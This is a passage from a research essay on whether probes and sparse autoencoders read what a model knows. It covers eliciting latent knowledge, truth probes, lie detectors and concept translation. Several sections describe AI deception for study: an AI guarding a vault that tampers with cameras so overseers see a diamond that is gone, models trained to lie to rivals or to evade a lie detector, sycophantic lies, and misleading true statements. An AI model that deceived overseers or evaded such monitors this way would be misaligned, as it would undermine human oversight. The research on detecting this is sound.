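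*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* found that TPP hardly changed between autoencoders trained on 5 million and 500 million activations, and took this as a sign that separating classes requires little data. But in one design, only 2% of the latents learned from 5 million activations closely matched a latent learned from 500 million. With 50 million, 29% did. Given the audit, it is at least as plausible that TPP can't detect the difference between these autoencoders.

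### Do latents make better probes?

Another way to judge autoencoders is to test whether they help with a practical task. If latents correspond to concepts the model uses, a probe trained on latents should need less data and be less affected by misleading data than one trained on raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-9B with 113 binary classification datasets.

They compared probes trained on 16 or 128 latents with five ordinary methods trained on the activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. Picking the best probe after seeing the test results would favour whichever side had more probes. So for each dataset they chose a method using validation data and measured it on separate test data, once with the latent-based probes among the options and once without. The latent-based probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, but average test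 performance fell slightly when they were available.

The researchers had expected latents to help most in difficult conditions, so they also tried as few as two training examples, unbalanced classes, and training labels with up to half flipped at random. On average, latents didn't improve results in any of these conditions. On eight datasets where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, logistic regression usually generalised better.

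One of the eight shows how a latent can match a label and still be narrower than it. The task was to detect the phrase "living room", and a latent described as "mentions of living rooms" did so with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all, which testing on the English dataset alone could not have shown.

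Early signs of an advantage for latent-based probes weakened when the researchers improved the baselines. These probes beat ordinary ones on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token of each text. Taking each latent's highest value over the whole text raised the share to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

In one case, a latent was more accurate than its score against the labels indicated. The CoLA dataset labels sentences as grammatical or not, and one latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text. Many of the sentences where it fired despite a "grammatical" label did turn out to be ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models rejected 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 sentences. Where the vote rejected the label, the latent agreed with the vote more often than a logistic regression probe did. Some of this advantage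 comes from the comparison itself, because a probe trained on incorrect labels learns to reproduce their errors. Still, scoring against the original labels would have counted some of the latent's correct answers as mistakes.

The 113-dataset comparison tests whether latents are useful for probing, and these autoencoders' latents mostly are not. The results don't show whether the latents are the model's own units. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. The artificial data supports this point, since logistic regression on raw activations already reached an F1 of 0.974 there, and a perfect dictionary could have added at most 0.026. An autoencoder could therefore recover exactly the right units and still look useless in this comparison. It could also do well without recovering them, because a latent that combines several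 of the model's units might happen to suit the task.

### What artificial concepts leave out

The audit's evidence that sparse probing works depends on how Chanin built the artificial concepts. Each one is either a true feature or a simple combination of two or three, so a short rule is always enough to define the human concept in terms of the model's features. "Letter L" fits this pattern, and so, nearly, does "black" in Othello, which follows from "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is.

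It doesn't cover concepts that no short rule can build from the model's features, or features that are not single directions, such as the circle formed by the days of the week. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that features in real networks may not be linear and that their data may lack properties nobody has thought to include. They argue that the failures on their data are due to autoencoder designs, not to the assumption that features are directions. The failures show that the designs fall short even when that assumption holds, but they can't show that it holds in a language model.

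The test did not cover two of the measures that depend most on human knowledge, description scores and RAVEL. Artificial features have no names for a description score to assess, and RAVEL needs a real language model whose answers an edit can change.

Chanin drew the features for the probing tasks at random from those the autoencoders had room to learn, so the tasks were a fair sample of what each dictionary should contain. Human labels cover only the features that people have noticed, named and found worth annotating. An autoencoder could recover those features well, miss most of the others and still get a high probing score. The correlation of 0.87 therefore holds for real labels only if autoencoders recover labelled and unlabelled features about equally well, which nobody can check without a list of the unlabelled ones.

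## Can human labels show whether a method reads what a model knows?

Labels for grammar or first letters are mostly right, though they leave out whatever people never marked. When researchers want to find out what a model knows, the labels may be wrong, because the model may know something the labellers don't.

### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators. Its core is a predictor, which uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge whether predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video that model rates highly.

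Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken it. The predicted video would look fine. But the predictor could hardly predict the video accurately without representing the tampering in some form, so the information is somewhere in its activations. Extracting it is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

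The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter is a kind of probe, and people's answers are its labels. Researchers can train it only on scenes they are sure about, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is easy to see. They then have to hope it answers honestly about scenes people can't judge.

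To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with networks of linked variables, but not the same ones. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while people have one for where the diamond is. Two very different reporters fit the training data:

- The **direct translator** computes the human variables from the predictor's variables. It searches the points in space for the diamond and gives the human name for that place, such as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack".
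- The **human simulator** takes only the video and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

People are right about the training scenes, so the two reporters give the same answers on them and have the same loss. If people do mislabel a scene, the simulator copies the mistake and gets a lower loss than the translator. The translator also needs a way to calculate the human variables from the predictor's, and that calculation may be long or may not exist.

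### Grading the two reporters

Suppose an evaluator tests both reporters on 100 scenes that people can check and 10 scenes with undetectable tampering. In those 10, the diamond is gone, but the labellers see only the video and mark it as present.

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 100 checkable scenes | 100 | 100 |
| 10 tampered scenes, labelled from the video | 0 | 10 |
| Total out of 110 | 100 | 110 |
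| The same 10 scenes, graded on what happened | 10 | 0 |

An evaluator who relies on the labels picks the simulator, which is wrong in every case that matters. If the evaluator leaves out the tampered scenes, the methods tie. Adding labellers wouldn't help, even if they all agreed, because the same video would mislead them all. Only someone who learned what happened in another way, such as by opening the vault, could fill in the last row.

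Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy scenes would be honest, because translating what the predictor has already computed may be the most natural way to answer. They don't claim that training would produce a simulator instead, but they want a training method that works even in the worst case, so one consistent story in which a method fails is enough for them to reject it. They also consider richer sets of training scenes and argue that none of them solves the problem.

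Researchers who test elicitation methods on real models can either look for knowledge without using labels or build models whose outputs are wrong in ways the researchers understand.

### Searching for truth without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses the first approach. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

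1. Turn each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both through the model and save the activations. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Apply a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No".
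4. Adjust the probe's weights to minimise the average of

loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to a number close to 1. The probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises it unless one of the probabilities is near zero. With *p*⁺ = 0.9 and *p*⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With both at 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

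Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with their answers balanced between the two options, gave 67.2%, and logistic regression trained on the correct labels gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. This didn't affect most models, but it lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, which suggests that CCS was reading something other than the answer the model was about to give.

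Burns and colleagues still used labels after training the probe. The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so they chose whichever reading was more accurate on the test set, although they also outline a way to choose without labels. All the accuracies measure agreement with human answers, on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive.

### Other features that pass the consistency test

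Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out knowledge, because a probe can reach a loss of zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. If *h* is 1 when the property holds and 0 when it doesn't, the probe can answer *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The first term of the loss is then [*h* − *h*]² = 0. The second is the square of the smaller of *h* and 1 − *h*, which is also 0.

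The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express the property or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on several models, including DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They ended each prompt about a film review with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, while many of its runs identified the added word perfectly.

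In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and CCS predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third version, the prompt showed Alice classifying a few example texts by topic, and she always misclassified texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. The prompt didn't include her opinion on the final text. When that text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, gave the answer Alice would have given.

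A probe that outputs Alice's opinion resembles the human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues expect methods after CCS to have the same problem, because representing what different people and groups believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Those beliefs are roughly consistent, so stricter consistency tests wouldn't necessarily exclude them. The researchers admit that the probe in the second experiment may have done something simpler, such as checking whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

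Logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all of these experiments. This gives little reason to expect it to work for the SmartVault, because anyone can label a film review by reading it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that nobody has a well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think the model knows.

### Models that make known mistakes

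Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, took the second route. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" is in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name is "Bob". In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so the model should call "23 + 45 = 68" true for Alice and "23 + 45 = 78" true for Bob. They did this for twelve tasks and eight base models, producing 96 quirky models.

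The main experiment imitates the SmartVault situation. Researchers train a probe on Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each dataset, where they can trust both the model and the labels. They then test it on Bob's hard questions, the hardest quarter, where the model's answers are unreliable. Nobody could grade this test in a real application, but the researchers can here because they know the correct answers.

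They measure success by how much of the gap between Bob's answers and Alice's the probe closes:

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the average AUROC of a probe trained to give Bob's answers, 0.53. The ceiling is the average AUROC of a probe trained to give correct answers in Alice's prompts, 0.87. The best method had an AUROC of 0.79, closing about three quarters of the gap.

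| Training method | Gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% |
| Difference between average activations | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 68% |
| CCS, trained on Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS, trained on all questions | 15% |

When difficulty didn't change between training and testing, the best method recovered 89%. CCS was attractive because it needs no labels and so can be trained on all the questions, but doing that made it much worse.

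The choice of layer also mattered. Probes on middle layers usually gave the correct answer in Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers sometimes gave the answer the model was about to output. An evaluator can't choose the layer by checking the probes' answers on Bob's prompts, since that would require the missing labels, so Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer where the probe did nearly as well on trusted questions as at its best layer.

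These results are the best evidence so far that a probe can behave more like a translator than like a copy of the output, but the conditions were favourable. Training on Alice's prompts ensured that the model had learned the correct answers, a single name triggered the mistakes, and people can answer even the "hard" questions. With more varied prompt wording, the average gap recovered on one model, Mistral 7B, fell from 63% to 41%.

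Mallen and colleagues also tried to flag Bob's hard questions without recovering the right answers. They recorded the outputs of probes in all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far their outputs on each new question departed from that pattern. The best versions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. Such a detector can flag a model's output as untrustworthy without a label for what is wrong.

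Trained models make good tests only if they hold the beliefs that experimenters assume. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that many existing ones don't, so a lie detector's success or failure on them is hard to interpret. The study therefore trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs appear in their written reasoning and carry over to new tasks. It also found that detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse when the lie came from training.

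A language model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Part of its advantage came from the selection, since the study had used written reasoning to verify the beliefs. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) took a related approach and planted one specific secret.

### When the truth and the expected answer coincide

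In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model will give. Mallen and colleagues noted that a probe trained on these prompts could learn to read either one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolated this ambiguity in a small game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival.

| | Ally | Rival |
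|---|---|---|
| Secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Answer the task prescribes | 1 | 0 |

In conversations with allies, the labels for "true bit" and "prescribed answer" are identical, so if researchers fit a probe only on those conversations, the data equally support calling it a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In conversations with rivals, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to 1.

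A version of Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward, lied to rivals every time. In its last layer, a probe fitted on conversations with allies had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it detected the prescribed answer almost perfectly. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. Without that second result, a researcher might conclude that training had erased the truth or taught the model to hide it.

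That second probe could not have worked out the bit by combining the prescribed answer with whether the listener was a rival, because linear probes can't make that combination. They failed on disc colours in Othello for the same reason. So the activations held the bit in a more direct form, though this may have been only a copy from the prompt, as Jayabahu acknowledges. The experiment doesn't test whether the model uses the bit. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples.

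Testing on trusted data couldn't have revealed the problem. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different instructions to deceive rivals. For one instruction, Jayabahu compared a probe refitted on that version of the model with a probe fitted earlier on another version. Both probes scored perfectly on new conversations with allies, but with rivals the refitted probe's AUROC was 0.080 and the earlier probe's was 0.986.

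Fitting on both kinds of conversation works because someone knows the true bit when the model lies. In the SmartVault, people would mislabel the scenes with undetectable tampering, which are the examples needed to tell the translator from the simulator. A model may also have learned to defeat a particular probe. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) includes a model trained to evade the study's own readout.

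### Does a truth probe transfer to other kinds of statement?

A probe that reads what a model takes to be true should work on statements unlike those it was trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested this with negated statements. They trained probes on LLaMA 30B using labelled statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. In one layer, the probes correctly classified 82% of new scientific statements such as "The earth orbits the sun", but only 37% of negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

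Probes that ignored the negation would have scored about 18%, so these probes responded to it somewhat, but they still scored below chance. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 57%. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned something that correlates with truth in simple statements.

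Bao, Zhang and colleagues suggest in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that the failure came more from the model than from the probes. They trained four kinds of simple probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, in models of increasing capability. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights could barely classify even affirmative statements, so the distinction did not come from the probes themselves.

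Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar. Still, the trend fits the idea that weaker models have separate categories for "true affirmative statement" and "true negated statement" where people have one. If so, a probe's failure to transfer can accurately reflect the model's categories.

The widest comparison is by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and statements that were true or false by definition, as a matter of fact, by logic, within a work of fiction, or in ethics. Probes trained on any one of these transferred well to the others. They failed almost entirely, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on two further datasets:

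- **Sycophantic lies.** The researchers first asked the model a science or mathematics question without any context. They asked again with a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted it as a lie. These labels depend on what the model said the first time, not only on the correct answer.
- **Expectation-inverted lies.** The prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expects falsehoods. Here a true statement counts as the lie, because it goes against what the user expects.

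When the researchers trained a probe on the expectation-inverted lies and tested it on the ordinary kinds of truth, its AUROC was about 0.28, well below chance. This is partly due to the labels, because a probe that tracked plain truth but learned from this dataset which end of the scale means "honest" would rank ordinary statements backwards. The score therefore reflects what the researchers chose to call a lie as well as how the model represents truth.

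A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each one as a probe trained only on that dataset. Ying and colleagues infer that general truth directions exist alongside specific ones, and that training on one kind of statement picks up a mixture of the two. A general direction may exist even if a probe trained on one kind of statement fails on others. But the joint probe was trained on labels for every kind of statement it was tested on, so its success doesn't show that it would work on a kind nobody can label.

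The angle between a probe and one trained on the new dataset predicted how well the first probe would transfer. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in transfer, while a version that gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary explained 98%. A low cosine similarity, like those Ramaswamy and colleagues found between directions for the same concept, may therefore make two probes look more different than they are in practice.

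### True, false and unknown to the model

Most truth probes can only answer "true" or "false". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that a model may have no information either way. People label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false because they can check a map. A model whose training data never mentioned Bissau doesn't hold the statement to be false, so a probe that returns "false" matches the human label but misreports what the model knows.

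The researchers tested 16 open models on true, false and invented statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The invented statements used made-up names so that no model could know them, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Binary probes often confidently classified these statements as true or false, even after the researchers added a procedure that lets a probe abstain.

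Their own method, sAwMIL, trains separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither" and combines their outputs. It also searches the whole statement for the informative words instead of relying on the last one. It classified statements and transferred to new subjects better than the binary probes did. The "true" and "false" probes didn't point in opposite directions, as they would if truth and falsehood were two ends of one scale. Yes-or-no labels can hide this because they count everything that isn't true as false.

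The third category, "neither", doesn't remove the dependence on human labels. Only invented statements get that label, so a statement about a real but obscure city is still labelled true or false, even if the model has never encountered the city. If a model knew nothing about Bissau, a probe that correctly classified a statement about it as "neither" would be marked wrong.

Deception also doesn't require a false statement. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models can reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false. Labeling such a statement "true" would be correct but wouldn't reveal the deception.

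### When does an internal state count as a belief?

These experiments assume that there is something in the model for a truth probe to read. With people, economists can find out what someone believes by offering bets or paying for accurate forecasts. A language model can't collect the money and may not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore look inside the model and propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like, each a matter of degree:

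- **Accuracy.** The state is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** It is consistent across negations, combinations of statements and rewordings. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false.
- **Uniformity.** The same way of decoding it works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use.** The model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

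Human labels are needed mainly to test accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language by first assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. The test questions must have settled answers, but on such questions many other properties coincide with truth, including "true and easy to check online" and "accepted by scientists", so high accuracy can't rule them out. We can test coherence without knowing the answers, since we know, for example, that the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd. But this test has the same weakness, because "most Westerners believe this" is also fairly coherent.

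A human simulator could meet the first three conditions, because people are right about settled questions, hold roughly consistent beliefs, and have beliefs on most subjects. The use condition has a better chance of distinguishing the simulator from a translator. In the SmartVault, changing the predictor's representation of the tampering should change the predicted video, while changing its representation of what an onlooker would believe should not. This test is weaker for a language model, which may use representations of people's beliefs to predict what they will write.

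Use is also hard to test because a model's output depends on more than its beliefs. An honest model and a deceptive one both benefit from better information but use it differently. Researchers can edit the supposed truth direction and check whether answers get worse, but results so far are mixed. Ying and colleagues found that steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made it slightly worse. So the general direction, which best met the uniformity condition, did poorly on use, and the directions the model did seem to use each worked for only one kind of statement.

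## What if the model's concepts have no counterpart in ours?

To report what a model knows, a direct translator has to compute human concepts from the ones the model uses. In Othello, converting "mine" or "yours" to "black" is simple, but the conversion may be harder in other models. Christiano and colleagues call the search for the right correspondence between the model's concepts and ours ontology identification. In 2021 they couldn't say whether it made up 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge.

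### Lower, higher and messy

A model might work at a lower level than people do, tracking atoms, for example, where people think about solid objects and liquids. Or it might work at a higher level. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term forecasts from laws about how ideas spread through a society, without representing what any individual wants or believes.

Christiano and colleagues think a deep mismatch about physics is useful for simple examples but unlikely in practice. They worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which the model's categories are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and may not even be what a person would call abstractions. They give the example of large language models, where researchers recognise some of the internal computation but there is much they do not recognise. The unrecognised part may use familiar concepts that nobody has identified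 yet, or it may be alien and have no short explanation. They add that models could become harder to understand as they surpass human abilities.

### Translating the position of a diamond

In the SmartVault, the translator is a short program that searches the predictor's positions for the diamond and reports the human name for its location. If the vault takes up positions 0 to 9 in each direction and the diamond is at (4, 7, 1), the program reports "inside the vault". The same program works for a thousand positions or a billion, though it takes longer to run on more positions, so a large number of variables is not an obstacle by itself.

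But much of the translation is already built into this predictor, because "diamond" is one of the values a position can have. If the variables recorded only atoms, the program would also need a rule for recognising a diamond from an arrangement of carbon atoms. If they recorded only physical fields, it would need a rule for recognising atoms as well.

Anyone who expects a probe to find a human concept in a model makes three assumptions, each of which can fail separately: that a translation exists between the model's concepts and ours, that it is short enough to learn, and that the probe's score is enough to distinguish it from rival translations.

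### Does a translation exist?

In the weakest sense, a translation exists if the model's activations differ between any two situations where people would give different answers. A large enough table could then list the right answer for every activation. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely produce different activations, so such a table exists for any question that the prompt settles.

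The guarantee doesn't cover facts that the input doesn't specify, such as what happens off camera. A probe can recover those only if the model has computed the answer or something that determines it. A model that predicts how a gas behaves from its temperature and pressure alone has no information about where a particular molecule is, so no probe can extract that molecule's position.

The AI that forecasts from social laws is a less clear case. Christiano and colleagues expect that one could derive predictions about individuals from its laws, and that the AI would be good at predicting what individuals say. A probe could then answer questions about people from those predicted words, which would make the probe a human simulator.

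### Is the translation short enough to learn?

At first sight, the translator should be easier to learn than the simulator, because it needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the simulator needs a complete copy of how people reason about the world. A penalty on complexity during training should therefore favour the translator.

Christiano and colleagues reply that the two grow differently. The simulator's length depends only on the human model of the world, so it stays the same however large the predictor becomes. The translator may need another set of rules for each layer of abstraction between the human concept and the predictor's variables. Suppose that imitating people takes 1,000 lines of code, and that translating takes 200 lines plus 300 for each extra layer:

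| The predictor's variables describe | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Solid objects | 200 | 1,000 |
| Molecules | 500 | 1,000 |
| Atoms | 800 | 1,000 |
| Fields | 1,100 | 1,000 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a penalty that selects the translator when the predictor is simple can select the simulator when the predictor is more sophisticated. Training a separate probe for each question delays this reversal but doesn't prevent it. Christiano and colleagues admit that the physical example is unrealistic and can't continue forever, because physics has a limited number of layers. They think other mismatches could have the same effect.

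They are more hopeful about penalizing running time. The simulator has to reason through the human model for every question, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables, the translator might still have to check a huge number of them. They leave open whether some set of training questions could make translation reliably faster than simulation.

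Researchers usually prefer simple probes, such as linear ones, because they have little capacity to memorise labels, but this also limits how well they can translate the model's concepts into ours. If the right translation takes many steps, a probe that passes every memorisation control will miss the concept, and a probe large enough to find it could also have learned it from the labels.

So far, truth probes show no sign of the problem getting worse. Bao and colleagues found that simple probes transferred to negated statements better in more capable models. But people can check all of those statements, so the finding doesn't test the argument, which is about models that understand things people don't.

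### Can any labels be made to come out true?

A probe that fits the labels may still mistranslate the model's concepts. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a general version of this problem in "Models and Reality" (1980). His argument draws on theorems of logic, including the theorem that for any consistent set of sentences, there is some collection of objects, and some way of assigning the words to them, that makes every sentence true. If the world contains enough things, we can therefore match the words of any consistent theory to things in the world in a way that makes the theory true, so the truth of its sentences can't settle what its words refer to.

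For a probe, the labels correspond to the theory and the activations to the world. Training searches for a mapping that makes the labels true. If any mapping is allowed, "the diamond is in the vault" can mean "the activation is on this list", and a list can be made to fit any set of labels.

Even a linear probe can fit arbitrary labels if the dataset is small enough. LLaMA-3-8B's activations have 4,096 entries, so a linear probe has 4,096 weights and a constant. It can fit any yes-or-no labels on 4,097 examples perfectly, including labels from coin tosses, unless the activations happen to line up in a special way. Hewitt and Liang worried that a powerful probe could learn any labelling of words. Putnam made the same point about every way of connecting human words to something else, so replacing the probe with another flexible method doesn't solve the problem.

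Testing on new examples exposes arbitrary lists, because a list doesn't cover activations that aren't on it. Systematic mappings can pass the test. Some agree with the intended mapping in every possible situation, so they give the right answers, though they may be wrong about which part of the model represents what. Others, such as the human simulator, agree with it only where people can judge, so new examples with human labels don't expose them either.

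David Lewis replied to Putnam in 1984 that some things are more natural candidates than others for what a word refers to, so an assignment of referents can fit all the sentences and still be wrong. Researchers who prefer simple probes make a similar assumption. That assumption helps only if the intended translation is simpler than its rivals, which becomes doubtful as the predictor grows.

### Concepts that different minds must share

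Some concepts may be so useful that any good predictor of the world has them in some form. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which this must be true. A latent here is a variable that someone infers rather than observes, such as the temperature of a gas, not a unit of a sparse autoencoder.

Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. They make the same predictions about them, but their models may contain different latents. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

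- **Mediation.** Once Λ is known, *X*₁ reveals nothing more about *X*₂: P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) P(*X*₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either observation alone is enough to work out Λ: Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

In a gas at equilibrium, measuring either of two well-separated chunks gives the temperature, which is redundancy. Given the temperature, the exact motions in one chunk reveal nothing about those in the other, which is mediation.

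Suppose Bob's latent also mediates between the observations. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can then be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If Alice's latent is natural, each observation determines it, so it is part of what the observations share, and Bob's latent must capture everything they share. Conversely, Bob could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent. Alice's latent must be a function of either one, so each observation must determine it.

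The theorem also holds approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes whether heads or tails was more common in each batch. The second batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's result. The theorem implies that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

This suggests that graders should examine the human concept before the model. If a labelled concept is natural, any model that meets the other conditions has the information needed to compute it, so a low score would suggest a fault in the method. But many pairs of observations have no interesting natural latent. The theorem also does not limit the length of the function, so it supports the premise that a translation exists but leaves the other two premises open. Wentworth and Lorell accept that someone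 would still have to work out which words correspond to which latents.

The approximate version is also weakest where latent knowledge matters most, because the error is averaged over all situations. Suppose two cameras film the pedestal, and in one scene out of 1,000, tampering makes both show a diamond that isn't there. If the footage is otherwise reliable, it leaves only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the diamond. A translation could have an error that small and still be wrong in every scene with tampering.

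### Do models converge?

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models converge in practice. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), their Platonic representation hypothesis holds that as models grow and improve, their representations approach a shared space that reflects the statistical structure of the world. If so, models with different designs, and even image and text models, would arrange the same things in similar ways.

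Much of the evidence comes from neighbour overlap. If one model's three nearest neighbours for "robin" are "sparrow", "wren" and "finch", and another model's are "sparrow", "finch" and "eagle", the overlap is two out of three. Such comparisons can favour large models for reasons unrelated to their concepts. Researchers often report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 layer pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so their best match tends to be higher by chance.

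Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this kind of inflation. Neighbour overlap still rose with model size, but the rise in a global measure, which compares all the similarities between items, largely disappeared. They concluded that models converge only on local neighbourhoods. Two papers from this autumn dispute that conclusion. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that models also converge on larger-scale patterns of which items are related, but agree much less on the distances between them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction can remove the global trend when researchers apply it to the best match over layers. They regard global convergence as an open question.

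If models agree on which items are neighbours, that gives some support to broad categories such as "bird", whose members are close together, but much less to categories with precise boundaries. None of these measures compares models with human labels. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similar arrangements don't determine what the representations are about, and that models could converge on the same spurious correlations.

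Another reason to expect language models to share human concepts is that people wrote most of their training text. A model that predicts what people write about furniture needs something close to their concept of furniture, including the mistakes they make in applying it. To predict a text whose author counts whales as fish, a model has to use that author's category. Training on human text is therefore a good reason to expect a model to represent what people would say about the diamond, but a weaker reason to expect it to represent the diamond's real location in the same terms. And in the comparison by Shani and colleagues, larger language models didn't match human categories more closely than smaller ones.

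### What AlphaZero taught grandmasters

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, had no human games to learn from. It became stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked inside it for concepts that people lack:

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, of clearly different strength, preferred different moves. Such positions probably call for something the program learned late.
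2. For each candidate concept, they compared the activations **z**⁺ along the line of play AlphaZero chose with the activations **z**⁻ along worse lines. They looked for a vector **v**, with as few large entries as possible, such that **v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ at every step.
3. They tested whether the concept was teachable. An earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the final one less than 20% of the time, trained on positions that exemplified the concept and then tried new ones. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
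4. They tested whether the concept was new by trying to rebuild **v** from directions in AlphaZero's activations, using 17,184 positions from its own games and then as many from human games. They kept the concept only if its own games always gave the better fit. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

Four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried to learn some of the concepts. Each attempted puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

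| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

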